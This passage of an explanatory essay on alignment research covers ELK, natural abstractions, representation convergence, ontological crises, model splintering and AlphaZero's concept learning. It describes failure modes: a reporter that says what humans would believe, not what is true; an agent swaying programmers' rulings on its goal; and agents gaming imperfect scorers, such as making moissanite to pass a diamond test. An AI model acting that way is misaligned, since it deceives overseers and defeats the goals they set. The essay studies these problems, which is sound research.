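Better data might distinguish the two. A person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people and then supply the true answers. Christiano and colleagues object that a reporter could still pass by reasoning more thoroughly within human concepts. Such a reporter would fail once the AI used physics that no human knew. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training may find useful knowledge more efficiently than any process that people can follow. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model predicts the footage best.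 That model might contain no variable for diamonds or robbers, and people could then label only the footage itself.

The alternative is to penalise the human simulator for how it works. It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so one option is to penalise complexity. But the human model has a fixed size, whereas the translator may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the translator could need to be very complex just to count the people in a room.

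Penalising a reporter for using the predictor's final results can still fail, though it looks better because an honest answer should depend on the diamond rather than the predicted picture of it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal. By then, the predictor has already computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter that answers as early as it can may say the diamond is safe even if the robber then steals it. They were more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work, but they left open whether suitable training data could make this advantage decisive.

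ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a group of proposals that tried to detect the human simulator by testing whether another model could use the reporter's internal activity to predict human behaviour. The direct translator also needs human concepts, so the test would have to distinguish a reporter that knows people's concepts from one that simulates their beliefs.

These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible way it could fail. They say they do not know which reporter ordinary training would find, and they could not say whether the mismatch of concepts made up 5 or 50 percent of the remaining difficulty.

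Experiments give some support to the claim that systems hold more knowledge than they express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites 2022 findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about truth from a model's internal activity without labelled answers. But researchers can check such results only on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, the truth and the belief of a well-informed person mostly agree, so the results don't show whether the researchers found the truth or that belief.

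### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Pointing would be much easier if different minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* states this natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that basic features of the world lead almost all cognitive architectures to converge on specific ontologies. Wentworth's example is the concept of a tree. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that the same pattern occurs in many places, and that examining one tree tells it something about the others.

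The essay argues that more capable systems would probably converge on some human concepts but not others. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features that people use, so a more capable system would probably keep them. In theoretical physics, people regularly replace their own concepts with better ones, and a more capable system would presumably go further. Other concepts are useful only for a particular purpose. Nobody would group pieces of wood as pawns if chess didn't exist, and researchers have found concepts in AlphaZero that even human chess players lacked. The essay bases its predictions about convergence on plausibility and does not test them.

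Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the hypothesis a mathematical basis. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Λ has to meet two conditions:

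- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, or at most some small error ε.

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. For two distant regions of gas in a sealed container, temperature approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it from either region alone, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one region gives us no more information about those in the other.

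The theorem assumes that Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition, so anything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through it. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ both carry Λ, so Bob's variable must determine Λ. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's guarantee must cover this choice, so X₁ alone must determine Λ, and the same argument applies to X₂. The guarantee therefore holds exactly when both conditions do.

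Small errors do only limited damage. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The concept is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this, mostly from nearly fair coins. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so their best guess is wrong at most 6 percent of the time.

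A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from each part separately and the parts are independent once its value is known. If X₁ is the grandmother's face and X₂ is her voice, her contentment fits these conditions poorly. She may smile out of politeness, so her contentment cannot be worked out from her face alone. A cold would affect both her face and her voice however contented she was, so the two are not independent once her contentment is known. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the care robot's model contains her contentment.

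Even where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variable contains the relevant information. If that variable is the full state of every molecule in one region of the gas, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never have computed a temperature or used one to plan. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that he would. A natural latent is the smallest variable that links the two parts, so a system with limited capacity that predicts one part from the other will tend to compute it. The theorem helps to show that a matching concept exists, but they add that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

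### How similar are the representations of different models?

Wentworth and Lorell cite everyday evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if it had to consider every possible grouping of objects. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text.

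To test this, researchers give images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare the resulting representations. One measure, neighbour overlap, finds the k items that each model places closest to a given item and counts how many the two models share. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but notes that the measures disagree.

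Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two unrelated models can score well on some similarity measures simply because they are large. The CKA score of unrelated representations grows with the ratio of the models' width to the number of test items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and a 12-layer and a 48-layer model have 576. Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, which is 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items.

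Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions and counting only similarity beyond what the mismatched pairs produced. Afterward, the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap remained significant, although the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend and those that lost it also compare different things, since some compare relations between items and others compare distances.

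Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction turned the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 family of language models. They traced this reversal to correcting the best match over all layers. When they compared a fixed layer, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the correction did not change the trend's sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

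Shi and colleagues also reexamined a study by Koepke and colleagues, which had found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of test items. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, two models have to agree on the closest 1 percent, but among 100,000 items they have to agree on the closest 0.01 percent. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly stable for some kinds of model. They were less impressed by evidence that models share a tree linking all the items by their shortest connections. About 88 percent of the shared links in these trees joined an item to its single nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeated the local result.

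*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured alignment may reflect chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow, and that even real alignment does not show that two models represent the same thing. The shuffling test addresses much of the first concern for neighbour overlap. The second still applies, because two models can treat the same photographs as similar for different reasons.

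Shared neighbourhoods would help with pointing in familiar cases. If someone labels a few pictures of contented people, a system that groups pictures as people do can extend the label to similar ones. But the overlap is only partial, and these tests use ordinary pictures and captions. A system that optimizes hard for contentment may look for situations unlike any of them, such as a face that it keeps fixed in a smile. Similarity among ordinary photographs is weak evidence about whether the system would classify that face as people do.

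## What happens to a goal when the system's concepts change

As a system learns, it can replace the concepts in which someone first stated its goal. If it adopts a better model with different states, its utility function U assigns no values to those states, and the system can't rank its plans until something translates U. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the old definition no longer applies, although the region is as warm as before.

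Designers could avoid the crisis by never letting the model change, but de Blanc points out that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. Pärnpuu gives the example of a program that analyses gene sequences. Its owners want it to learn from new discoveries in genetics and keep doing the same job.

### De Blanc's translation between two models

De Blanc worked out how to translate a goal from one finite state model to another. Each model has a finite list of hidden states, a table Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x, and a table A that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) must share the same actions and observations.

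The translation is a table φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. A new state's score is the average of the old states' scores, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the models behave, not on the names of their states. He also wants φ to be close to a plain renaming when the models differ in little besides those names.

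To get this, he looks for a second table, φ⁻¹, that translates from old to new, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. The old model predicts the result of an action in the new one in three steps: translate the new state into old ones with φ, apply the old transition table, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined table φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Adding the reverse simulation and the observations gives the quantity to minimise:

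Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities, Q, approximates a true set, P. It equals Σ P log(P/Q), added up over all the starting states. It is zero if Q is exact and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra φ⁻¹ or φ in each observation term, but tables of those sizes can't be multiplied, and his description leaves it out.)

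### The corridor that turned out to be longer

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program used hill climbing, starting from random tables and repeatedly making small changes that lowered the total. The second column below gives φ from the best of ten runs. The third gives the translated scores for the agent's goal, and the last gives the scores under the same φ for a different goal, which is to finish on the second square of the old corridor.

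| Square in the new model | Corresponding old square | Score for "right end" | Score for "old square 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved, because the agent should still go to the right end. The observations guarantee this. If φ gave square 5 no chance of being the old right end, the old model would assign zero probability to what the agent sees there, and the total would be infinite.

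The middle square has no such anchor. A step right from square 3 always leads to square 4, but the translated old model assigns a probability of 0.36 to this and about 0.50 to arriving at the right end. This mismatch adds about 1.5 bits to the total. A four-square corridor can't exactly match a five-square one, so the program could only spread the error around.

A goal about the old second square can be translated in two ways, because that square was both next to the left end and two steps short of the right end. In the longer corridor, square 2 fits the first description and square 3 fits the second. The translated scores favour square 2 and hide this ambiguity, but the programmer may have meant either square. De Blanc noticed a milder version of the problem in his own example. Since the corridor is longer than expected, perhaps the agent should stand one step short of the right end, though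 he thought this stretched plausibility.

The method can also fail to determine how a goal should be translated. Hill climbing found several local optima, which are translations that no small change improves, so the result depends on the random start. Repeating the search and keeping the best result helps, but not when two translations are equally good. Suppose both models include a hidden switch that one action flips and no sensor detects. Exchanging "up" and "down" in φ and φ⁻¹ leaves the total unchanged, so a goal of having the switch up could just as well be translated into a goal of having it down.

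De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, or agents whose sensors or motors change. He imagined that programmers would state the goal in one model they understood and have it translated automatically into many others before switching the agent on. They would have to describe the whole family of possible models in advance, so the approach doesn't help with concepts outside that family.

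### Why the discovery of molecular motion did not abolish heat

People's concepts have changed like this before, and people kept most of what they cared about. In *Rescuing the utility function*, on Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines that people valued warmth in the world for its own sake, not just the feeling of it. Scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Nobody gets a warm feeling from picturing moving particles, so someone might conclude that heat doesn't exist and there is nothing left to value.

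Yudkowsky replies that this conclusion assumes a value judgement, that only heat without parts is worth having. Physics explains what heat consists of, but the bathwater is as warm as it was before. His rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y by default takes X's place in a person's values. One way to apply it is to ask what someone would have valued if they had grown up knowing that X consists of Y and nobody had told them to be upset about it.

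The heat example is easy because physics translates heat into moving particles. These can break the bonds that hold ice together and speed up slower neighbours, so they account for everything heat was known to do. De Blanc's method likewise matches states by what they do. The rule gives less guidance when the old concept covered different things. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with that of a fireplace, they might keep valuing both or decide they had only ever cared about one.

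Sometimes the old concept was a mistake. Suppose people had believed heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value the fluid. Yudkowsky would go back to the feeling that came before the theory and attach that to moving particles, since it would be silly to look for the real thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but keeps helping the poor because she now thinks it decent. But Yudkowsky doesn't know how far back to go in general. He notes that Christian theology seems to have contributed to opposition to slavery, so discarding every moral belief with a factual mistake in its history could discard some of the best ones.

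He also concedes that consistency doesn't force anyone to accept his rule. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is coherent, and so is one that values moving particles. He offers the argument as advice to people who are still undecided, so it is weak evidence about what a machine would do. AIXI-atomic, which in effect cares only about carbon atoms without parts, is coherent and has no reason to take the advice.

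### Edge cases that need a new value judgement

Even when a goal seems easy to translate into a new model, the model can contain things that the old concept didn't clearly include or exclude. A diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons will find that some carbon atoms, carbon-14, have two more neutrons than carbon-12. They form the same chemical bonds but weigh more. Arbital points out that no further fact about the atoms would settle whether they count as carbon for the goal. Yudkowsky's later definition of diamond settles this by ignoring neutrons, but he already knew about neutrons when he wrote it.

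Arbital's other example is how much to care about chimpanzees. People used to value whole human minds, and then learned that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have some of the same parts, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language. Even if all the facts about their brains and abilities were known, redefining "person" in terms of neural parts would still mean deciding how much people should care about chimpanzees. Someone could make that decision without noticing, believing they were only updating a definition.

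This objection limits what a formula could achieve, but it doesn't defeat the default rule, since ordinary diamonds and ordinary people carry over to the new concepts without trouble. Arbital suggests splitting the task, so that a formal method handles the core, binding the goal at least to carbon-12, and something else detects the edge cases and refers them to the programmers. Edge cases are rare in nature, but a skilled optimizer can make them common. For example, carbon-14 hardly matters for mined diamonds, but an agent that builds diamonds atom by atom can choose which isotopes to use.

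Asking the programmers also gives the agent a reason to influence their answer. An agent with a large stock of carbon-14, for example, would score higher if they ruled that it counted. Arbital therefore proposes that the agent treat the boundaries of its goal as a fact about the past, which nothing it does now can alter. It suggests starting with a toy problem in which an agent learns a simple causal model, a program finds the goal's object inside that model, and new information then changes the model. The goal should concern something well removed from the sensors, such as the cause of the cause of what they register.

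### Model splintering

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification covers several problems of different difficulty. In some, the model becomes more or less detailed while it describes the same environment, as with atoms and nuclei. In others, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and a serious insult in another.

Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers both. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, explains it with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police AI with the old definition would count heart transplants as killings and arrest the surgeons.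 People now generally use brain death instead, and they would have to revise that too if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of features that usually occur together, and that the concept splinters when they no longer do. A goal splinters when several versions of it agree on all the old cases but disagree on new ones. A classifier trained only on images of wolves on snow and foxes on grass may have learned to tell white from green. One medical system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. This can happen even if the classifier's concepts stay the same, because its training never determined which feature it should use. The ambiguity stays hidden until the circumstances change.

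The proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept to new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method for this on a simple video game in which the agent must collect a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and gave the agents no further reward.

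A standard agent went right and ignored the coin unless it was on the way. The researchers' method, ACE, first collected images from 50 of the new levels. It used these and the original rewards to produce two candidate goals, one for each reading. A person could then choose between the goals by looking at one typical image for each, which gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then practised on the new levels, using its estimate of the chosen goal as its reward. A "prudent" version did without the person and maximised the average of the two goals.

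| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 0.09 bits |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 0.24 bits |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 0.37 bits |

The result is encouraging, but for a narrow problem. The coin was visible throughout training and no new kind of object appeared, so the method had to choose between two interpretations of the goal that the agent's images already distinguished. The person could also tell at a glance which interpretation was right, which would not be possible with the SmartVault's complicated plans. ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper gives no score for an agent trained with real rewards on the new levels, so it is hard to tell whether those misses come from a wrong goal or from poor play. The algorithm is also proprietary,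 and Armstrong worked at Aligned AI, the company involved in the test.

More varied training can prevent ambiguity about which feature is the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was. But designers can only separate features in training if they expect those features to occur separately. Someone training a system in 1850 to prevent deaths would not have thought to include heart transplants, in which a patient survives the removal of their heart.

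### Full skill and no settled target

None of these cases damages the system's ability to predict or plan. The corridor agent predicts better after its discovery, and with enough moves it can finish on any of the five squares. Compared with ending up on a random square, that is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of optimization. If its goal was the old second square, it goes to square 2 under the translated scores. All 2.3 bits then serve the programmer's goal if the programmer meant the square next to the left end, but the same moves fail every time if the programmer meant the square two steps short of the right end.

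More computing power would not help the agent choose between these readings, because it already knows everything about the corridor. It needs information about the programmer. Hedging doesn't help either, since the agent can't finish on both squares. The prudent agent in the coin game did better because it could often satisfy both of its goals by collecting the coin and then going right.

An agent in this position may keep acting. If nobody chooses how to interpret its goal, something else will determine the interpretation, such as the random start of a hill-climbing program or a network's tendency to learn the simplest feature that fits its data. Its behaviour may then look as purposeful as before, and an observer who saw only how well it planned could not tell that its goal had changed.

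## How reward builds new concepts: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The corridor agent's goal became unclear when its concepts changed. Reinforcement learning can also start from a goal that a system's concepts do not express and change those concepts until the system is good at reaching it. The clearest examples are AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, and AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi. Both started from random weights and learned only by playing against themselves.

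### The training loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned the game. Its network receives the positions of the black and white stones, with some recent history. It gives a probability p to each move and a value v to the position, from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win. Training repeats four steps:

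1. In each position, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations guided by p and v, and turns its visit counts into new move probabilities π.
2. The program draws its move from π and does the same for the other side until the game ends.
3. An ordinary program applies the rules of Go to the final position. It labels each position in the game z = +1 if the player to move went on to win and z = −1 if that player lost.
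4. Training adjusts the network's weights θ on positions from recent games to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value output. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network then guides the next round of searches. A search usually finds stronger moves than the network alone proposes because it examines where the moves lead, and the network learns to imitate them.

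The formula contains no Go concepts, and only the scoring program defines a win. The network still develops concepts because they reduce the loss. Suppose it gives the same value to two equally common kinds of position. The player to move wins 90 percent of games from one kind and 10 percent from the other. The best single value is 0, which leaves an average squared error of 1. If the network told them apart, it could output 0.8 and −0.8, reducing the error to 0.36. But if the winning chances were 51 and 49 percent, telling them apart would reduce the error by only 0.0004. Training therefore favours distinctions that often decide games, which can leave a strong player with blind spots where a distinction rarely matters.

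Each new distinction the network learns also changes the games that follow. Once the value output responds to whether the opponent can still capture a group of stones, the search can look for moves that make a group safe. Those moves become training targets, and the program starts to play games in which both sides can protect their stones. Other differences then decide who wins, and the network can learn those too.

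### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and in what order

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. After three hours, it mostly captured stones greedily, as a beginner would. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and "life and death" (whether a group of stones can escape capture). By 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variations.

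Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a fleeing group, and the chase can run across the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders early because the pattern is one simple step repeated. Silver and colleagues do not say why the program took so long. One likely reason is that each layer of the network combines information only from neighbouring points, so following a chase across the board takes many layers. How hard a concept is for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a network.

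Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network was better than the self-taught one at predicting those moves and the winners of professional games, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. The two networks had learned to do different things because they were trained to optimize different scores.

A larger version trained for 40 days and 29 million games reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. AlphaGo Fan, the searching program that beat the European champion in 2015, rated 3,144. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. The distinctions in the network's weights were thus enough to play almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, and looking ahead made the full program far stronger.

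### Looking for chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Games alone do not show what a network computes. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), written with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examines the inside of the chess network at many points in its training. A longer preprint by McGrath and colleagues (2021) gives more detail.

They defined a concept as any function that gives each chess position a number. For example, a simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for king safety, threats and mobility, which is how freely the pieces can move. For each concept, layer and saved copy of the network, they fitted a linear probe

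c ≈ w · z + b

where z is the list of 16,384 numbers that a layer produces and w is a list of weights. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that the probe had to find the concept in the network and could not build it for itself. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means one no better than always guessing the average.

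The board determines the value of every concept, so a layer can only make that information easier to read, not add to it. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared each score with the scores of probes on the raw board and on the untrained network, and they checked that probes trained on random numbers scored zero. For many concepts, both comparison scores were low, so the later rise must come from training.

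The scores for many concepts stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly over the first ten or so layers. From 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with a score above 0.75. The score was also high for whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead, even though the search could have done this for it.

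McGrath and colleagues also fitted the network's value output as a function of six Stockfish concepts. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. This order makes sense given the training loss, because in games between weak players the side with more pieces usually wins, whereas king safety matters more once both sides can attack properly. The standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

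Before he had seen any of these measurements, Kramnik found a similar sequence in 100 games between each pair of successive versions. He thought the version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it misjudged material in complicated exchanges, and that the main advantage of the version from 64,000 steps was its understanding of king safety in unbalanced positions.

In a second training run from different random weights, the concepts developed in much the same way, but the preferred moves did not always match. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs gave about 90 percent of their probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave more than 85 percent to a pawn move. The two replies are about equally good in theory, so the reward did not favour either. Training on a score fixes the distinctions that affect the score, but chance can determine the others.

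### What the probes missed

Some concepts had low scores throughout training, and a few stayed near zero. One example is the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, which matters to human players because those pawns block the bishop. Many of the low-scoring concepts concern pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on the probe's weights may explain the low scores, since a position usually has more pawns than other pieces and information about them may be spread over many numbers. The network may represent these concepts in a form that the probe cannot read.

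In well-trained networks, probe scores for threats and differences in piece counts peaked at an early layer and were much lower in later ones. Probing only the last layer would therefore have missed these concepts. The network may have used them in further calculations and then discarded them, or encoded them in a more complicated way.

A high score doesn't prove that the network uses a concept either, because the probe could be detecting something that merely correlates with it. The usual test is to change one concept and leave the others alone, but in chess this is often impossible. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen also puts the king in check. Researchers can instead change the network's internal activity, though McGrath and colleagues warn that this may push the network into states it never normally enters. Sandmann and colleagues changed Leela's moves by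 steering it away from safe play, which is better evidence that it uses that concept than a probe can give.

Probes are also limited to concepts that people have already named. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, a 2026 paper, describes methods without this limit, such as sparse autoencoders. These break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, and researchers then work out what that is. According to the paper, a related method has already revealed tactical concepts in a chess network.

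### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If reward can build concepts from nothing, some of them may be new to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find such concepts and teach them. They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it rated clearly worse, and looked for the v with the smallest total weight that satisfied

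v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along the worse one. The resulting direction is a candidate for what the better plan increases. They used the opposite inequality to find what a plan avoids.

Most candidates found this way could be noise, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that passed two tests. Another AI agent that lacked the concept had to improve faster at similar positions after seeing examples, and the concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than grandmasters' games, although the raw positions from AlphaZero's games varied in fewer.

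In one example from Schut and colleagues, most strong players would press their attack on the side where the opponent's king stands. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side. This slow plan gives the opponent time to prepare, but it is the only one that keeps the advantage. The team found such concepts hard to describe without oversimplifying, so they used puzzles to teach them.

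Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports how often each player's answer agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Player | Before teaching | After teaching |
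|---|---|---|
| First grandmaster | 0% | 42% |
| Second grandmaster | 33% | 58% |
| Third grandmaster | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth grandmaster | 38% | 44% |

If the phases were equally long, these percentages mean that the four players together solved 24 of 52 puzzles after the teaching, compared with 13 before, with individual gains of five, three, two and one. This suggests that they learned something, but there is too little data to measure how much. All four players received the teaching, so there is no comparison with grandmasters who spent the time on ordinary puzzles. In one case, a concept did not get across at all. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

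The concepts may also be more familiar than "new to humans" suggests. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. The grandmasters could learn them from a few examples, presumably because they already knew the underlying ideas. A concept not built from familiar ideas might have failed the test because the grandmasters couldn't learn it quickly enough, or the search might have missed it, since it covered only linear directions.

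Some of what game-playing networks learn may be far from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different kind of network, which plays at grandmaster level and has 270 million weights. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The network could also be using concepts early and then discarding or re-encoding them, a pattern McGrath and colleagues found.

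This network learned chess by sequence prediction, not through AlphaZero's loop, so reward is not the only way to build chess concepts. Lomasov and colleagues also report that its rating falls from 2750 to near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The goal of the game is the same, so the drop must come from what the network had learned about reaching it.

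### What had to be in place

AlphaZero is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim that a system can only become good at goals its concepts already express. Before training, neither of the network's outputs had any useful relation to winning. After training, McGrath and colleagues could read many human chess concepts from the network that were absent at the start, though not every concept they looked for. The same method produced superhuman play in Go and shogi. A designer who wanted a different goal, such as finishing with pieces on light squares, would mostly need to change the scoring program.

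A defender of the claim could reply that winning was never outside the system's vocabulary, because checkmate is a short formula over the positions of the pieces, which the network receives as input. That is correct, and it limits what the example proves. The network had a way to describe the goal but lacked the intermediate concepts, like king safety, that predict success long before it arrives. AlphaZero shows that a system can acquire such concepts for a goal that is easy to check. It doesn't show what would happen with a goal whose success can't be detected from the input, such as sweetness for the fruit robot without a sugar sensor.

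Even for a visible goal, the training depended on several conditions, the most important being a scorer that tracks the goal. The rules of Go and chess give the right result for every finished game with very little computation, and skilled play can't make them give a wrong one. The chess runs McGrath and colleagues studied had one small exception. In four out of five games, the program could resign early if its own value estimate put its expected score at 5 percent or less. The results of resigned games therefore depended partly on the network's judgement, but the remaining fifth of the games were played to the end, so their results could still correct that judgement.

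Some attempts also have to succeed. Self-play ensures this because the opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the odds near even. Even when two beginners play Go, one of them wins, so the game provides close to one bit of information about what works. An attempt that succeeds one time in a thousand provides about 0.011 bits on average, so it would take almost 90 attempts to learn as much. Most goals outside games have no evenly matched opponent. A beginner trying to synthesise diamond would fail every time and learn almost nothing from the reward, unless someone gave partial credit for intermediate steps.

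The number of trials also matters. A person who played one game of Go an hour, day and night, would need more than 500 years to play the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run. The program could play them in three days because games are quick to simulate and losing one does no damage. It also had a perfect world model, since the rules determine exactly how each move changes the board. Finally, the network needed enough capacity to hold what it learned. The larger network and longer run produced a program that won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had beaten top professionals 60 to 0.

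No program can look at the world and count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, so an agent trained to make real diamond has to be scored by some other measurement. Jewellers often use a device that tests how well a stone conducts heat, because diamond conducts it far better than glass does. Moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, conducts heat well enough to pass many of these tests. If a laboratory rewarded an agent whenever a stone passed, and moissanite were easier to make, training would build concepts for making moissanite. The agent would get better at this with every round, and its score would rise just as AlphaGo Zero's did.

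A laboratory test would work better because it can tell the two materials apart by their crystal structure, but it takes too much time and equipment to run on millions of attempts. Designers could train a second network to predict the test's results and reward the agent with those predictions, which would again take little computation. The agent would then be searching for stones that the second network misjudges, including kinds that the laboratory had never tested. Formal proofs and computer code are closer to Go because a program can check them with little computation, which is part of their appeal as training tasks for language models.

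## What training on a single reward leaves out

AlphaGo Zero learned concepts because they helped it win. A program trained this way may have a poor model of anything that does not affect its reward, which matters when someone gives it another goal. It may also lack concepts that would help it earn the original reward, if the situations that call for them are rare in training.

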